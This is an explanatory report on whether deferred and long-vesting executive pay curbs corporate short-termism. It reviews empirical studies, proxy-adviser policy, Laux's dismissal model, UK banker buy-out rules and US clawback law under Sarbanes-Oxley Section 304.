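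Companies invested less in the year they accelerated the vesting of executives' options. A one-standard-deviation increase in option acceleration lowered the investment rate by 0.052, or 24% of that rate's own standard deviation, according to the published estimate Sautner gives in *What Do Financial Economists Know About Short Termism*. The median accelerating company cut its combined capital expenditure and research spending by $14 million, according to the researchers' account of *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*. The companies soon reported higher earnings, and their share prices rose for a while. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

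The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 2014 draft estimated a cut of only $3 million for the median company, but it measured capital expenditure alone, relative to the industry average. *Do top executives behave myopically* (Sautner, 2016) already gives the $14 million figure, for capital expenditure plus research. But the estimated increase in option exercises shrank from sixfold in 2014 to threefold in 2016 and 65% in the later account. So it would be unwise to base a policy on the exact figure of $14 million.

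The $14 million cut was far larger than the $1.8 million a year in the quarterly study, but so was the change in incentives. Acceleration removed 78% of the incentives that chief executives had from unvested equity, whereas in an ordinary vesting quarter most of their unvested equity does not vest.

The accounting change has its own weaknesses as an experiment:

- The early deadline could have affected investment directly. A company that had to report option expenses sooner might have cut spending to protect its profits, even if its chief executive had no plans to sell. The check on earlier years can't detect this, because the rule didn't exist then.
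- The estimate applies only to companies whose decision to accelerate depended on the deadline. It can't show how companies that would never have accelerated would respond.
- Acceleration changed more than the horizon. Chief executives could now leave without losing their options, and more of them did, as *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018) shows.

Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang used the same rule to study the reduction in option pay that followed it. They found that companies moved into safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, and their total risk fell by 8%, but the level of investment did not change significantly. This is consistent with Ladika and Sautner's findings, since reducing option pay is a different change from vesting options earlier. But the rule affected companies in several ways at once, which makes it harder to attribute any one result to vesting alone.

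In the 2014 draft, the cuts appear only in industries with little competition, and mainly at companies that few analysts follow. That pattern fits myopia, because executives there can more easily get away with it. The draft also reports that companies that accelerated vesting did about 14% worse than the stock market over the following two years, after adjusting for risk. Weaker companies may have been more likely to accelerate vesting, so this doesn't show that acceleration caused the poor returns.

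### Buybacks and acquisitions

Nobody can observe the return on a project that never happened, so it may be better to study the actions companies take when equity vests. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2019) examines share buybacks and acquisitions between 2006 and 2015, with more than 93,000 quarters of data for each.

The later share price directly measures how good a buyback was. If a company pays $50 for its own shares and they are soon worth $40, it has made a bad purchase, whatever caused the fall. The share price is a less direct measure of a cut in research, because it also reflects hundreds of other decisions. The same is true of acquisitions, but they are often so large that they plausibly account for much of what happens to the share price afterwards.

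A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity makes a buyback 1.2 percentage points more likely in a given quarter, against a usual rate of 37.5%, and an acquisition announcement 0.6 points more likely, against 15.8%. These are small increases. The link with buybacks barely changes when the researchers control for research and capital spending, so executives aren't just paying out the money they saved by cutting investment. Moore (2018), whom the researchers cite, independently found more buybacks when equity vests, using monthly records he collected by hand for 750 companies.

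The next table shows how returns differ when the chief executive has one standard deviation more vesting equity. Returns are relative to the market and annualised.

| Period | After buybacks | After acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter of the event and the one before | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| First year afterwards | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| Third year | Not significant | −0.73% |
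| Fourth year | Not significant | −0.62% |

The pattern for buybacks and acquisitions also holds when the companies are compared with others in the same industry and with others that have similar characteristics. The published version, *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022), reports lower returns for two to three years after buybacks and four years after acquisitions. It also finds that the companies later write down more of what they paid for those acquisitions, which suggests they overpaid.

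The draft gives the example of Bazaarvoice, which sells software for customer reviews. In June 2012 it bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, and its share price rose above $20. Its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock before the US Department of Justice brought an antitrust case in January 2013. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal would eliminate their main competitor, so they could probably have guessed how regulators would react.

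This is the best evidence that executives with vesting equity do things that hurt long-term shareholders. Chief executives also tend to sell their own shares soon after the company buys some back, which they would be unlikely to do if they believed the shares were cheap. But harm to long-term shareholders isn't always a loss of value overall. When a company overpays for its own shares, the shareholders who stay lose what the sellers gain, and the chief executive may be one of the sellers. Value is lost overall only if the company gave up something useful to pay for the buyback, or if an acquisition makes the combined business worse. Edmans, Fang and Huang also cite research finding that the average buyback is followed by good long-term returns, so the claim is only that buybacks do less well in quarters when a lot of equity vests.

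The later losses also don't fully fit Stein's model, in which investors allow for the manager's incentives and so should not be disappointed on average. Here they are predictably disappointed. The researchers attribute this to investors overlooking vesting schedules, which they would have to piece together from proxy statements and footnotes. If they are right, executives may be more tempted to act myopically than Stein assumed, because doing so does mislead investors.

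### From a near vesting date to a longer schedule

Sautner reviewed this research and found some evidence that executive pay causes short-termism, but he warns that journals may prefer to publish studies that find an effect. All these tests use American companies, and the newest data end in 2016, before Britain moved to a five-year period for executives' shares.

Ladika and Sautner's test measures what happened when companies suddenly released options that executives had expected to wait for. The quarterly studies compare times when a lot of equity vests with times when little does. Neither kind of study covers companies that lengthened their vesting schedules. Ladika and Sautner nevertheless tell investors that longer vesting periods lead to more long-term investment and higher value creation, which their test doesn't establish.

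The difference matters because a longer schedule doesn't get rid of vesting dates. Suppose a company grants its chief executive $1 million of shares every year and the share price stays constant. With three-year vesting, $1 million vests each year. If the company switches to five years for new grants, nothing vests for two years, and then $1 million vests each year again. The temptation to cut investment before each vesting date is then as large as before, but the amount still unvested has grown from $3 million to $5 million.

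In theory, the larger unvested holding should discourage the chief executive from cutting investment. But in the quarterly investment study, unvested equity has no significant relationship with investment growth on any of the five measures. This is only weak evidence against a restraining effect, because the figure combines shares vesting in just over a year with those vesting in four years, and because boards choose how much to grant. Edmans and colleagues also suggest spreading vesting over all four quarters of the year. That would help only if one large batch reduces investment more than four small ones with the same total, but they assume in their equation that the reduction is proportional to the amount vesting.

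To test whether longer schedules work, researchers need to follow companies that adopted them and similar companies that did not. They need to keep measuring investment after the two years in which no shares vest, since investment might rise in those years simply because the chief executive has nothing to sell.

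## Whether longer vesting periods improve long-run results

A chief executive's pay usually vests on several dates, so researchers who want to compare companies need a single number for how late it arrives. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, calculate the pay duration of a year's package as follows:

Pay duration = (*v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₂*t*₂ + …) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)

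Here *v* is the value of each part of the pay and *t* is the number of years until it vests. Salary and bonus have a *t* of zero. If a grant vests in equal yearly installments over *n* years, its *t* is the average vesting time, (*n* + 1)/2.

| Part of the package | Value | Years to vesting | Value × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares that all vest after three years | $300,000 | 3 | 900,000 |
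| Shares that vest in four equal yearly parts | $200,000 | 2.5 | 500,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | | 1,400,000 |

This package has a pay duration of 1.4 years. If both grants vested only after five years, the duration would be 2.5 years. But it would also rise, to about 1.6 years, if the company abolished the bonus, even though no share would vest any later. A long pay duration can therefore reflect either late vesting or a high proportion of shares in the package.

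At large American companies between 2006 and 2009, pay duration averaged 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all top executives, according to Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, one of the researchers, considers this short because he puts the typical project at five to ten years. *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (2012), a draft of the same research, gives an average of only about five and a half months when everything chief executives already hold is included, because they own so many vested shares and options. Adding two years to the vesting period of their next grant would do little to lengthen their horizons.

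### Longer pay and more cautious accounts

Pay durations tend to be longer at companies with long-lived assets, lower risk and good recent share returns, as well as at research-heavy and growing companies. Defence and coal companies rank high. Securities firms had the 11th-longest pay durations of 48 industries, which seems to count against the idea that short-term pay caused the financial crisis, but the draft had only ten yearly observations of chief executives' pay in that industry.

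Pay duration is also related to how companies report their profits. Any profit figure depends partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and an optimistic estimate raises this year's profit at the expense of a later year's. Researchers use the term discretionary accruals for the estimated amounts that look unusual for that kind of company. In the draft, when a chief executive's pay duration is about a year longer, discretionary accruals that raise profit are smaller by 8% of their average. Pay duration has no significant link with those that lower profit.

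This fits the idea that executives with longer horizons have less reason to inflate profits, but there are other explanations. Volatile sales may increase a company's discretionary accruals and also lead its board to choose shorter vesting, because executives dislike waiting for an uncertain sum. Or a chief executive who dominates the board and plans to inflate profits may arrange to receive the shares early. The result also depends on the statistical controls. In the draft's comparison without controls, companies with longer pay durations have higher discretionary accruals.

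Gopalan and colleagues try to solve this by predicting each chief executive's pay duration from the pay of others in the same city and from movements in the whole stock market. They argue that neither should affect a company's accruals directly. The estimated effect of short pay duration is larger when they use this method. But companies in one city may share auditors, directors and business habits, and a rising market may change how much managers want to make their accounts look better. The abstract of the published article describes only a correlation.

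Longer vesting is not always better in their theory either. A risk-averse chief executive who has to wait years for most of their pay may avoid risky projects that shareholders would like. Including some short-term pay reduces that caution, which may be why riskier companies have shorter pay durations.

### Votes that narrowly passed

Shareholder votes provide better evidence about cause. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, collected 808 shareholder proposals for long-term executive pay that came to a vote at American companies between 1997 and 2012. Companies where such a proposal wins easily differ in many ways from those where it fails, so they used a regression discontinuity design, which focuses on close votes. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so if the two then diverge, the result of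 the vote is a likely cause. Before the votes, companies where the proposal narrowly passed were similar in size, profits, research spending and pay to those where it narrowly failed.

On the day of the vote, the shares of companies where the proposal narrowly passed did 1.14% better than those where it narrowly failed. This estimate comes from fitting a curve to all the votes on each side of the threshold. Only 65 votes were within five percentage points of the threshold. Comparing the two groups directly among those 65 gives 1.42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.7%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

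At the median company in the sample, 1.14% is worth about $160 million, or 17 times the median chief executive's annual pay. That is a lot for a vote that the board was free to ignore. Investors may have been pleased partly because shareholders had beaten management, whatever the subject of the vote. Still, long-term pay did rise substantially after proposals passed, and the companies changed in other ways:

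- Two to four years after the vote, return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher and the profit margin 1.9 points higher. Sales growth was 3.9 points higher, though this estimate just misses the usual 5% level of significance.
- Research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, compared with an average of 3.9%.
- Companies obtained about 3% more patents. A larger share of these were in fields new to the company, and more were either very widely cited or hardly cited at all. The patent data end in 2006.
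- An outside rating agency gave the companies higher scores, mainly for how they treated employees and the environment.

Flammer and Bansal also point to a dip in performance in the year of the vote, though it is too small to distinguish from zero. A dip would make sense if companies were paying for projects that take time to succeed. A year later, the estimates for all three performance measures are positive, but not significantly so. The evidence that executives accepted lower profits for a while is therefore much weaker than the evidence that research spending rose.

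The companies in the sample had, on average, more than seven times the assets of other listed companies. They resemble other large companies with activist shareholders, but Flammer and Bansal warn against assuming that the results hold for companies without such shareholders.

It is also unclear what the votes changed, because "long-term pay" here includes both shares and options that executives cannot cash in soon and plans that pay out if executives meet targets over several years. In 2005, for example, shareholders of the telecoms company Lucent passed a proposal, with 50.1% of the vote, asking for more long-term share-based pay and challenging performance objectives. So the study supports giving executives more long-term pay, but it doesn't show whether five-year vesting is better than three-year vesting, or whether boards should attach targets.

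No causal study of companies that lengthened their vesting schedules seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The closest earlier work may be *Duration of Executive Compensation and Maturity Structure of Corporate Debt*, which finds that companies with longer pay durations later have faster investment growth and higher market values relative to their assets. To help separate cause from correlation, the paper uses the option-accounting rule discussed in the last section and differences in how enforceable non-compete agreements are. But the paper is mainly about how companies borrow, and the accounting rule led companies to speed up vesting rather than slow it down.

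### Locked shares or three-year targets

The usual long-term award in the United States is the performance share. After three years, the executive receives a number of shares that depends on whether the company has met targets for measures such as profit. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, wants companies to drop the targets and provide a substantial part of each year's pay in ordinary shares that the executive can't sell for at least five and preferably ten years, even after resigning or retiring. Strictly, this is a long holding period rather than a long vesting period.

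The fund mainly argues that boards are bad at setting targets. The chief executive knows more than the board about what the company can achieve, and boards often adjust the measures before the three years are up. Targets may also distract executives with short-term milestones. If one bad year puts a target out of reach, the award no longer motivates anyone, and the board comes under pressure to grant a new one. An ordinary share, by contrast, still rises and falls in value with the company's performance after a bad year.

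*Time to rethink performance shares?* (Gjessing, 2024) reports that performance shares made up almost 90% of the growth in chief executives' pay at the fund's American companies from 2017 to 2023. These shares also pay out above target more often than below, so they cost more than the published figures. Gjessing cites a study by Marc Hodak, which found that large companies with performance shares did worse than others in their sectors between 2008 and 2017. The fund found the same for 2017 to 2023, after allowing for company size and market risk.

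Those figures don't show that performance shares raise pay or lower returns. A board that wanted to pay more would naturally have used performance shares, because investors were thought to prefer them. And a company whose shares are soaring can more easily ignore convention and pay its chief executive in simple stock, which would make simple stock appear to produce better returns. In its letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, *Comment on Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2025), the fund makes the more modest and defensible claim that it knows of no academic evidence in favour of performance shares.

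Supporters of targets also have good arguments, several of which the fund itself lists. A well-chosen target can measure executives' own contribution better than the share price can, and can reward a good strategic decision before the price reflects it. Ordinary shares are worth something even if the company does badly, whereas performance shares can lapse completely. Executives may also demand more pay if they have to wait ten years for it. Meridian Compensation Partners' *How Longer Vesting Periods Could Reshape Equity Pay* (2025) warns that some candidates will prefer employers whose shares vest sooner.

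Much of this disagreement is about how competent and independent boards are. In Hoffmann and colleagues' theory, an extra performance measure can't hurt a company that weighs it correctly, so a perfect board would use targets as well as long delays. The fund doubts that real boards weigh the measures correctly. If the fund is right, a cruder scheme that leaves boards less to decide could work better.

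### The change in ISS policy

Boards have not chosen freely between these designs. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. The consultancy Mercer notes that ISS used to expect most share awards to depend on performance. In a letter to ISS, *ISS Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (2024), Norges Bank Investment Management complained that boards granted performance shares even when they would have preferred simple ones, because they feared a negative recommendation. The popularity of performance shares is therefore weak evidence that boards think they work.

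ISS relaxed this policy for 2026. Awards that vest with time alone can now make up most or all of an executive's share pay without causing significant concern, provided the time horizon is long enough. ISS views a company more favourably if vesting and any holding period together last at least five years from the grant, according to JD Supra's *ISS and Glass Lewis Release Compensation-Related Updates For 2026 Proxy Season*. ISS also now compares pay with performance over five years instead of three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ISS and Glass Lewis 2026 Policy Updates* (2026).

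Investors themselves are divided. In ISS's 2025 survey, 31% of investors answering about American companies favoured three-year vesting followed by at least two years of holding, while 21% thought awards should always have performance conditions, however long the vesting period. These figures come from Benedict and King, in *Can Extended Equity Vesting Periods Break the Dominance of Performance-Based Compensation?*, which ISS-Corporate, the part of ISS that advises companies, published in March 2026. Benedict and King also compare companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market:

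| Share awards to the chief executive | Median revenue | Median shareholder return over five years | Median rise in chief executive's pay since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some with performance conditions | $1.79 billion | 10.7% | 31.2% |
| None with performance conditions | $250 million | 7.5% | 57% |
| Some that vest with time over five years or more | $702 million | 16.2% | Not given |

Benedict and King conclude that performance awards should remain the core of long-term pay. The first two rows seem to support this conclusion, but they compare large companies with much smaller ones without adjusting for size or industry. They also contradict the fund's findings, which do adjust for size.

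The seemingly favorable result for long vesting in the last row comes from only 27 companies, and all but two of them also grant performance awards, so it can't show how the fund's proposal would work. The companies also chose long vesting themselves, and the group had shrunk from 46 in 2020. If companies with poor returns were more likely to abandon long vesting, the ones that kept it would look successful even if it had no effect.

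ISS-Corporate has a business interest in the question because it sells companies advice on designing pay, and the article ends by offering that help. Norges Bank Investment Management doesn't sell such advice, but it has argued for locked shares since 2017 and also made its comparison itself.

### Why so few companies have long schedules

American vesting periods have become more uniform, and very long ones rarer, since shareholders gained a regular advisory vote on executive pay (Say on Pay) about 14 years ago. Yu (2025), in *Analyzing Time-Based Vesting Periods*, compares 500 of the largest companies before and after the vote was introduced. Before it, 35.7% made annual grants that took four years to vest fully, and 11.6% made grants that took longer. Now most use three years, only 6% go beyond four, and fewer than 2% require executives to hold shares after vesting. Yu links the shift to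 performance awards, which usually run for three years. If that is right, a reform meant to tie pay more closely to results also shortened the time some executives wait for their shares.

Tellez and Sterling report in *Most European executives are still paid on a 3-year basis, or less* that three years is the usual limit at European companies too.

Competition for executives is another explanation, and would apply even if longer vesting were good for shareholders in general. In the model in *Too Much, Too Soon, for Too Long* (Chemla, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), a company that makes its pay more attractive also improves the outside offers that executives elsewhere can use in negotiations. Each company ignores this cost to the others, so executives are paid too much and too soon. A company that moved to ten-year locks alone would have to pay extra to keep its executives, while a rule or shared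 investor policy that covered all companies would weaken the outside offers too. The new ISS policy could have a little of this effect, but it accepts long schedules without requiring them.

The US clawback rule, Rule 10D-1, doesn't cover shares that vest with time alone, so replacing performance shares with simple locked shares takes that pay outside the rule. If false profits push up the share price and an executive sells locked shares after they vest but before the company corrects its accounts, the rule doesn't require the company to recover any of the gain. A five- or ten-year lock reduces this problem, because the correction is more likely to come before the executive can sell.

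## What happens to deferred pay when an executive leaves or is dismissed

Unvested pay gives executives a reason to stay as well as to care about later results. In 2013 Angela Ahrendts, chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced that she would leave for Apple. She stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million share grant vested, as the 2015 draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* recounts. Companies often want executives to stay. But if executives also lose their unvested shares when the board dismisses them, long vesting gives them more to fear from dismissal, which can change how they run the company.

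### Good and bad leavers

Most share plans treat departing executives according to why they leave. Good leavers often include people who retire, fall ill or are made redundant. Bad leavers, such as those who resign or are dismissed for misconduct, lose all unvested awards. Dismissal for weak results without misconduct falls between the two, and plans differ in how they treat it.

Suppose an executive holds 90,000 shares that vest after three years, and leaves at the end of the first. Under forfeiture, the executive gets none of them. Under pro-rata vesting, the executive keeps 30,000 shares, for one year worked out of three. The plan also has to specify when those shares vest. If they vest on the day of departure, the executive can sell them at once and then has less financial reason to care how the company does. If they vest on the original schedule, the executive waits two more years, during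 which the company can still cancel them if it discovers misconduct.

*You can't take it with you* (Dahiya and Yermack, 2008) found that large American companies' option plans differed in their terms for retiring managers, but hardly at all for managers who resigned and might work elsewhere. Dismissed executives have often lost deferred pay. In a separate study of 179 departures, cited by Laux, Yermack found that executives generally forfeited unvested shares and options unless they had reached a minimum retirement age. Terms may have softened since. According to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Executive Severance Insights June 2026* (2026), an American executive dismissed without cause may keep a pro-rata part of the equity and also receive severance pay.

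### How long vesting can encourage short-termism

Volker Laux's model starts from the harsher terms, under which a dismissed chief executive loses all unvested options. It runs as follows:

1. The board hires a chief executive without knowing whether they are a good fit for the company. The chief executive has to make an effort to have any chance of being one.
2. The chief executive divides a fixed budget between a quick project and a slow one. The slow project is more profitable, but the board can't see how much money goes into each.
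3. The early results arrive. A bad fit always fails, and a good fit sometimes succeeds. The board therefore keeps the chief executive after a success and hires a replacement after a failure.
4. The late results arrive. The company can succeed only if the person now in charge is a good fit, and its chances are better if more of the original budget went into the slow project. The options pay out only if it succeeds.

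If all the options vest at the end, the chief executive needs an early success to keep them and a late success to make them worth anything. Spending money on the slow project makes the late success more likely but the early one less likely. So the chief executive puts too much into the quick project, even though the options seem to reward only the long run.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Half of the chief executives who make an effort are good fits. A good fit's chance of early success is 80% if the whole budget goes to the quick project and 40% if it goes to the slow one. These figures are reversed for late success. An early success earns the company $50 million and a late one earns $100 million. Replacing the chief executive costs $2 million. The options pay $10 million after a late success.

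| Share of the budget in the slow project | Chance of keeping the job | Expected value of the options if all vest late | Expected value if a fifth vest early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | $1.80 million | $2.22 million |
| 78% | 24% | $1.74 million | $2.28 million |
| 100% | 20% | $1.60 million | $2.24 million |

With late vesting, the chief executive does best by splitting the budget evenly. The company would earn $3.8 million more on average if all the money went into the slow project.

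Laux's remedy is to let some options vest before the board decides whether to keep the chief executive, but to bar their exercise until the late results are in. If a fifth of the options vest early, the chief executive in the example puts 78% of the budget into the slow project. The chief executive now loses less if dismissed, and still gains if the slow project succeeds under the successor. Cash severance also reduces the loss from dismissal, but it gives the chief executive no stake in the slow project because its value doesn't depend on the late results. Options that vest on dismissal work just as well, provided the executive must still wait for the late results before exercising them.

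The remedy makes the options more expensive because it weakens the incentive to make an effort. A chief executive who makes no effort is sure to lose the job, and would lose all the options under late vesting but keeps a fifth of them under early vesting. Those are worth $800,000 on average because the successor may do well. To make effort worthwhile again, the board has to enlarge the whole grant by about 22%. This raises the expected cost of the options from $1.80 million to $2.78 million. In the example, the better investment is worth about $2.4 million, which is more than the extra $0.98 million. But each further step towards the slow project costs more in options, and Laux finds that the best contract leaves some short-termism.

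Some short-term investment can be useful because early results help the board decide whom to keep. Laux compares this to a university department that wants ground-breaking research but encourages a new assistant professor to finish some smaller projects first. In the example, if the whole budget goes into the slow project, a chief executive who fails early still has a 37.5% chance of being a good fit, so the board will often dismiss the wrong person. That chance falls to about 17% if the whole budget goes into the quick project, but the extra information isn't worth the lost profit. If an early success earned $86 million instead of $50 million, the company would do best with a fifth of the budget in the quick project, even though the slow one would still be more profitable.

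The argument applies mainly to new chief executives, especially outsiders, whose ability the board is still judging. Someone who has run the company well for ten years has little to fear from one bad year, so long vesting works in the usual way for them. The argument also matters much less when a dismissed executive keeps a good part of the award.

Laux predicts that companies with valuable long-term projects, such as drug companies, will let more options vest early. But research-heavy companies tend to have longer pay durations. This counts against the prediction, although their boards may not have thought about dismissal the way Laux does.

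### Does unvested pay keep executives from leaving?

In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner study the 723 companies that dropped vesting periods on existing options to avoid an accounting charge. Like Ladika and Sautner's investment study, the paper relies on the companies' different deadlines. Dropping the vesting periods let a departing chief executive keep an extra $800,000 of options on average, about as much as a year's equity pay. In the published version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised the yearly rate of voluntary chief executive departures from 5% to 21.2%. In the 2015 draft, the rise was from 6% to 19%.

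These figures are much larger than the rise from 5.7% to 7.4% that the draft finds by simply comparing companies that accelerated more options with those that accelerated fewer. The main estimates cover only companies swayed by the deadline, which the researchers argue responded more strongly than the rest. That may be right, but it means that departures won't necessarily quadruple wherever a company shortens vesting.

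The study separates resignations from other departures well. Departures also rose among chief executives under 55, who were unlikely to be retiring, and at the most profitable companies, which rarely fire anyone. Outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not leave more often, so general trouble at these companies probably doesn't explain the increase.

It is harder to tell how many of these executives would have stayed for good. The companies shortened the wait for options by 19 months on average, so some chief executives may have left only a year or two sooner than planned, as Ahrendts might have done without £8 million to wait for. Consistent with this, the draft found that departures at the companies with the earlier deadline jumped and then fell back a year later. Earlier departures can still be expensive. Share prices fell by 1.5% around the announcements, or $29 million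 at the average company. Companies that lost executives later raised the pay of those who remained by 11%, relative to companies that lost nobody. Unvested options had probably let them pay less before the change.

Gopalan, Huang and Maharjan (2014), in *The Role of Deferred Pay in Retaining Managerial Talent*, study ordinary pay packages at about 1,800 American companies from 2006 to 2009. Chief executives whose pay duration is about a year longer are 1.16 percentage points less likely to leave voluntarily in a given year, which is a large difference relative to the average chance of 2%.

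For other senior executives, the estimated fall is 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the average probability of 1.6%. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the direction of the estimate is more believable than its size.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. A board that knows an executive is about to leave will probably grant little new stock, which shortens that year's pay duration. Executives with skills that are useful only at one company may both receive longer awards and have fewer other jobs open to them. To address these problems, Gopalan and colleagues use years in which a large grant, made more than two years earlier, vests. Executives are also more likely to leave in those years. This is better evidence that unvested pay keeps executives from leaving, but planned departures are still a problem, because someone who has already decided to go will naturally wait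 for the big vesting date.

Chief executives with longer pay durations are less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. Each extra year of duration is associated with a 1.07 percentage point lower chance of this, compared with an average chance of 1.86%. The researchers suspect this is because boards give longer awards to executives they rate highly and are slower to fire them, not because the pay itself protects anyone. The link is stronger at companies with more independent boards, which makes it less likely that weak boards are keeping their friends on to spare them the loss of unvested shares.

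For chief executives with above-median pay durations, a poor share return has no detectable effect on the chance of dismissal, though the sample contains only 114 forced departures. Many chief executives with long vesting therefore seem to have little reason for the fear of dismissal that is central to Laux's model. This fits Laux's view that long vesting suits established chief executives, but it does not show how new ones behave.

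### When the new employer replaces the award

A company that wants to hire an executive often offers a new award, called a buy-out, to replace the one the executive will forfeit. If the buy-out covers the full amount, resigning costs the executive nothing and the new employer bears the cost. Unvested pay then retains only executives whom no other employer is willing to buy out. Longer deferral leaves more to replace, as the law firm CMS's *Bonus buy-outs and other banking remuneration updates* points out, so part of its effect is to make hiring more expensive.

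Buy-outs weaken malus more than they weaken retention. Suppose a banker with £1 million of deferred bonus approves reckless loans and then moves to a rival, which grants a new £1 million award to replace it. When the loans fail two years later, the old bank has no deferred pay left to cancel, and the new bank has no reason to cancel its award because the loans weren't its own. The banker could even move because they expect the loans to fail.

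The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) describes four responses that British regulators considered. A ban on buy-outs would have made it harder for British firms to recruit, since other countries had no such ban. Clawback alone would have reached only the bonuses that had vested before the banker left. The regulators could also have required the old employer to let leavers keep their unvested awards. Malus would then have worked normally, but bankers would have had less reason to stay, and firms would have had to preserve even awards that no new employer would have replaced.

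They chose to make the replacement award revocable. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2016), a buy-out agreed since January 2017 works like this:

- The old employer gives the banker a statement of the unvested pay and how long it would have remained at risk. The new award can't be larger, and it must stay at risk for at least as long.
- The new employer puts a term in the contract that allows it to cut or recover the award, and tells the old employer that it has done so.
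- If the old employer later decides that it would have used malus or clawback, it notifies the new one, which must reduce the award or make all reasonable efforts to recover the money.

The old employer can now take money from someone who works for a competitor. It could use that power to frighten staff out of leaving, so it has to hear the banker's side first, and the banker can sue if the decision is unfair. The Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy allows cuts only for misbehaviour, material error or a material failure of risk management, not for a fall in the old bank's profits.

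The rule covers only material risk takers (staff whose decisions can materially affect the bank's risk) who move between firms under the same regulator. A banker who leaves London for a fund or a foreign bank outside the regime can still escape malus through a buy-out. Small firms are also exempt, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025).

### Losing pay for being removed and losing it for doing wrong

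Under the British rule, bankers lose money for what they did, wherever they now work, whereas executives who forfeit pay on dismissal lose it because they no longer have the job. Suppose a board wants to replace an honest chief executive only because somebody else would do better. If dismissal wipes out $5 million of unvested shares, the chief executive has a $5 million reason to resist, for example by choosing projects that show results quickly or by hiding early failures from the board.

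If dismissed chief executives instead keep their shares on the original vesting schedule, and the company can cancel the shares only for wrongdoing, an honest chief executive can leave without losing any. A dishonest one still has a reason to stay, because a successor might find the evidence. But staying helps only by keeping the wrongdoing hidden. If an investigation finds it, the chief executive will lose the shares whether or not they are still in the job.

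A company can offer these terms and still use unvested pay to retain people, by cancelling the shares of executives who resign and preserving those of executives it dismisses through no fault of their own. The retention studies show what happens when executives lose less pay by resigning, while Laux's problem comes from what they lose when the board dismisses them. Protecting the shares of dismissed executives removes some of the pressure to work hard, as in Laux's model, and gives both sides a reason to dispute why an executive left. An executive who wants to resign will try to have the company call it a dismissal, and a company that wants to save $5 million will look harder for misconduct. Meridian Compensation Partners already sees some American executives ask for both severance pay and the more generous retirement terms on their shares.

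## Clawback law in the United States from Sarbanes-Oxley to Rule 10D-1

American clawback law at first applied only after misconduct, but it now also covers honest mistakes. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Under Section 304 of the act, chief executives and chief financial officers can lose pay if misconduct, even if it was not their own, leads to a restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. Since December 2023, under Rule 10D-1, listed companies have also had to recover pay when a restatement corrects an honest mistake, and from a larger group of executives. Rule 10D-1 is much easier to trigger than Section 304, but it usually takes a smaller part of an executive's pay.

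### Section 304 and officers who did nothing wrong

Section 304 applies when misconduct has left a company's accounts materially wrong (roughly, wrong enough to matter to a reasonable investor) and the company has to restate them. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay all bonuses and incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false accounts. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's shares in those months. They owe the whole bonus, even if they would have earned part of it under accurate accounts.

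Suppose a company publishes false accounts on 1 March. The chief executive receives a $1 million bonus in April and makes a $2 million profit on shares in June. If the company later restates because of misconduct, the chief executive owes $3 million. A sale the following April would fall outside the 12-month period that began on 1 March, unless the company had by then published more false accounts, which would start a new period.

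Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that shareholders can't sue under it on the company's behalf. The SEC can also exempt anyone from it. The SEC was slow to enforce the section and didn't reach its first settlement with an individual until December 2007, more than five years after the act passed.

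Congress did not specify whose misconduct counts. The SEC tested the question in 2009 by suing Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million. The SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's fraud, or even of knowing about it. In *SEC v. Jenkins*, a district court in Arizona refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that chief executives can profit from false accounts without knowing that they are false. Jenkins settled in 2011 and returned $2.8 million (Posner, 2016). Most other district courts that considered the question also sided with the SEC, but because of the settlement, no appeals court ruled on it.

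In August 2016, the Ninth Circuit became the first appeals court to endorse the SEC's view that Section 304 reaches officers even without misconduct of their own, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*. The case, *U.S. SEC v. Jensen*, concerned Basin Water, a Californian company. The SEC alleged that Basin Water's chief executive, Peter Jensen, and chief financial officer, Thomas Tekulve, had helped to report millions of dollars of revenue that the company should not have counted. After a trial without a jury, a district judge rejected the allegations and ruled that Section 304 reaches officers only for their own misconduct. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling but did not establish that either man owed anything. It sent the case back for a jury trial, as Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Supports Expansive Interpretation Of SOX 304* (2016) explains.

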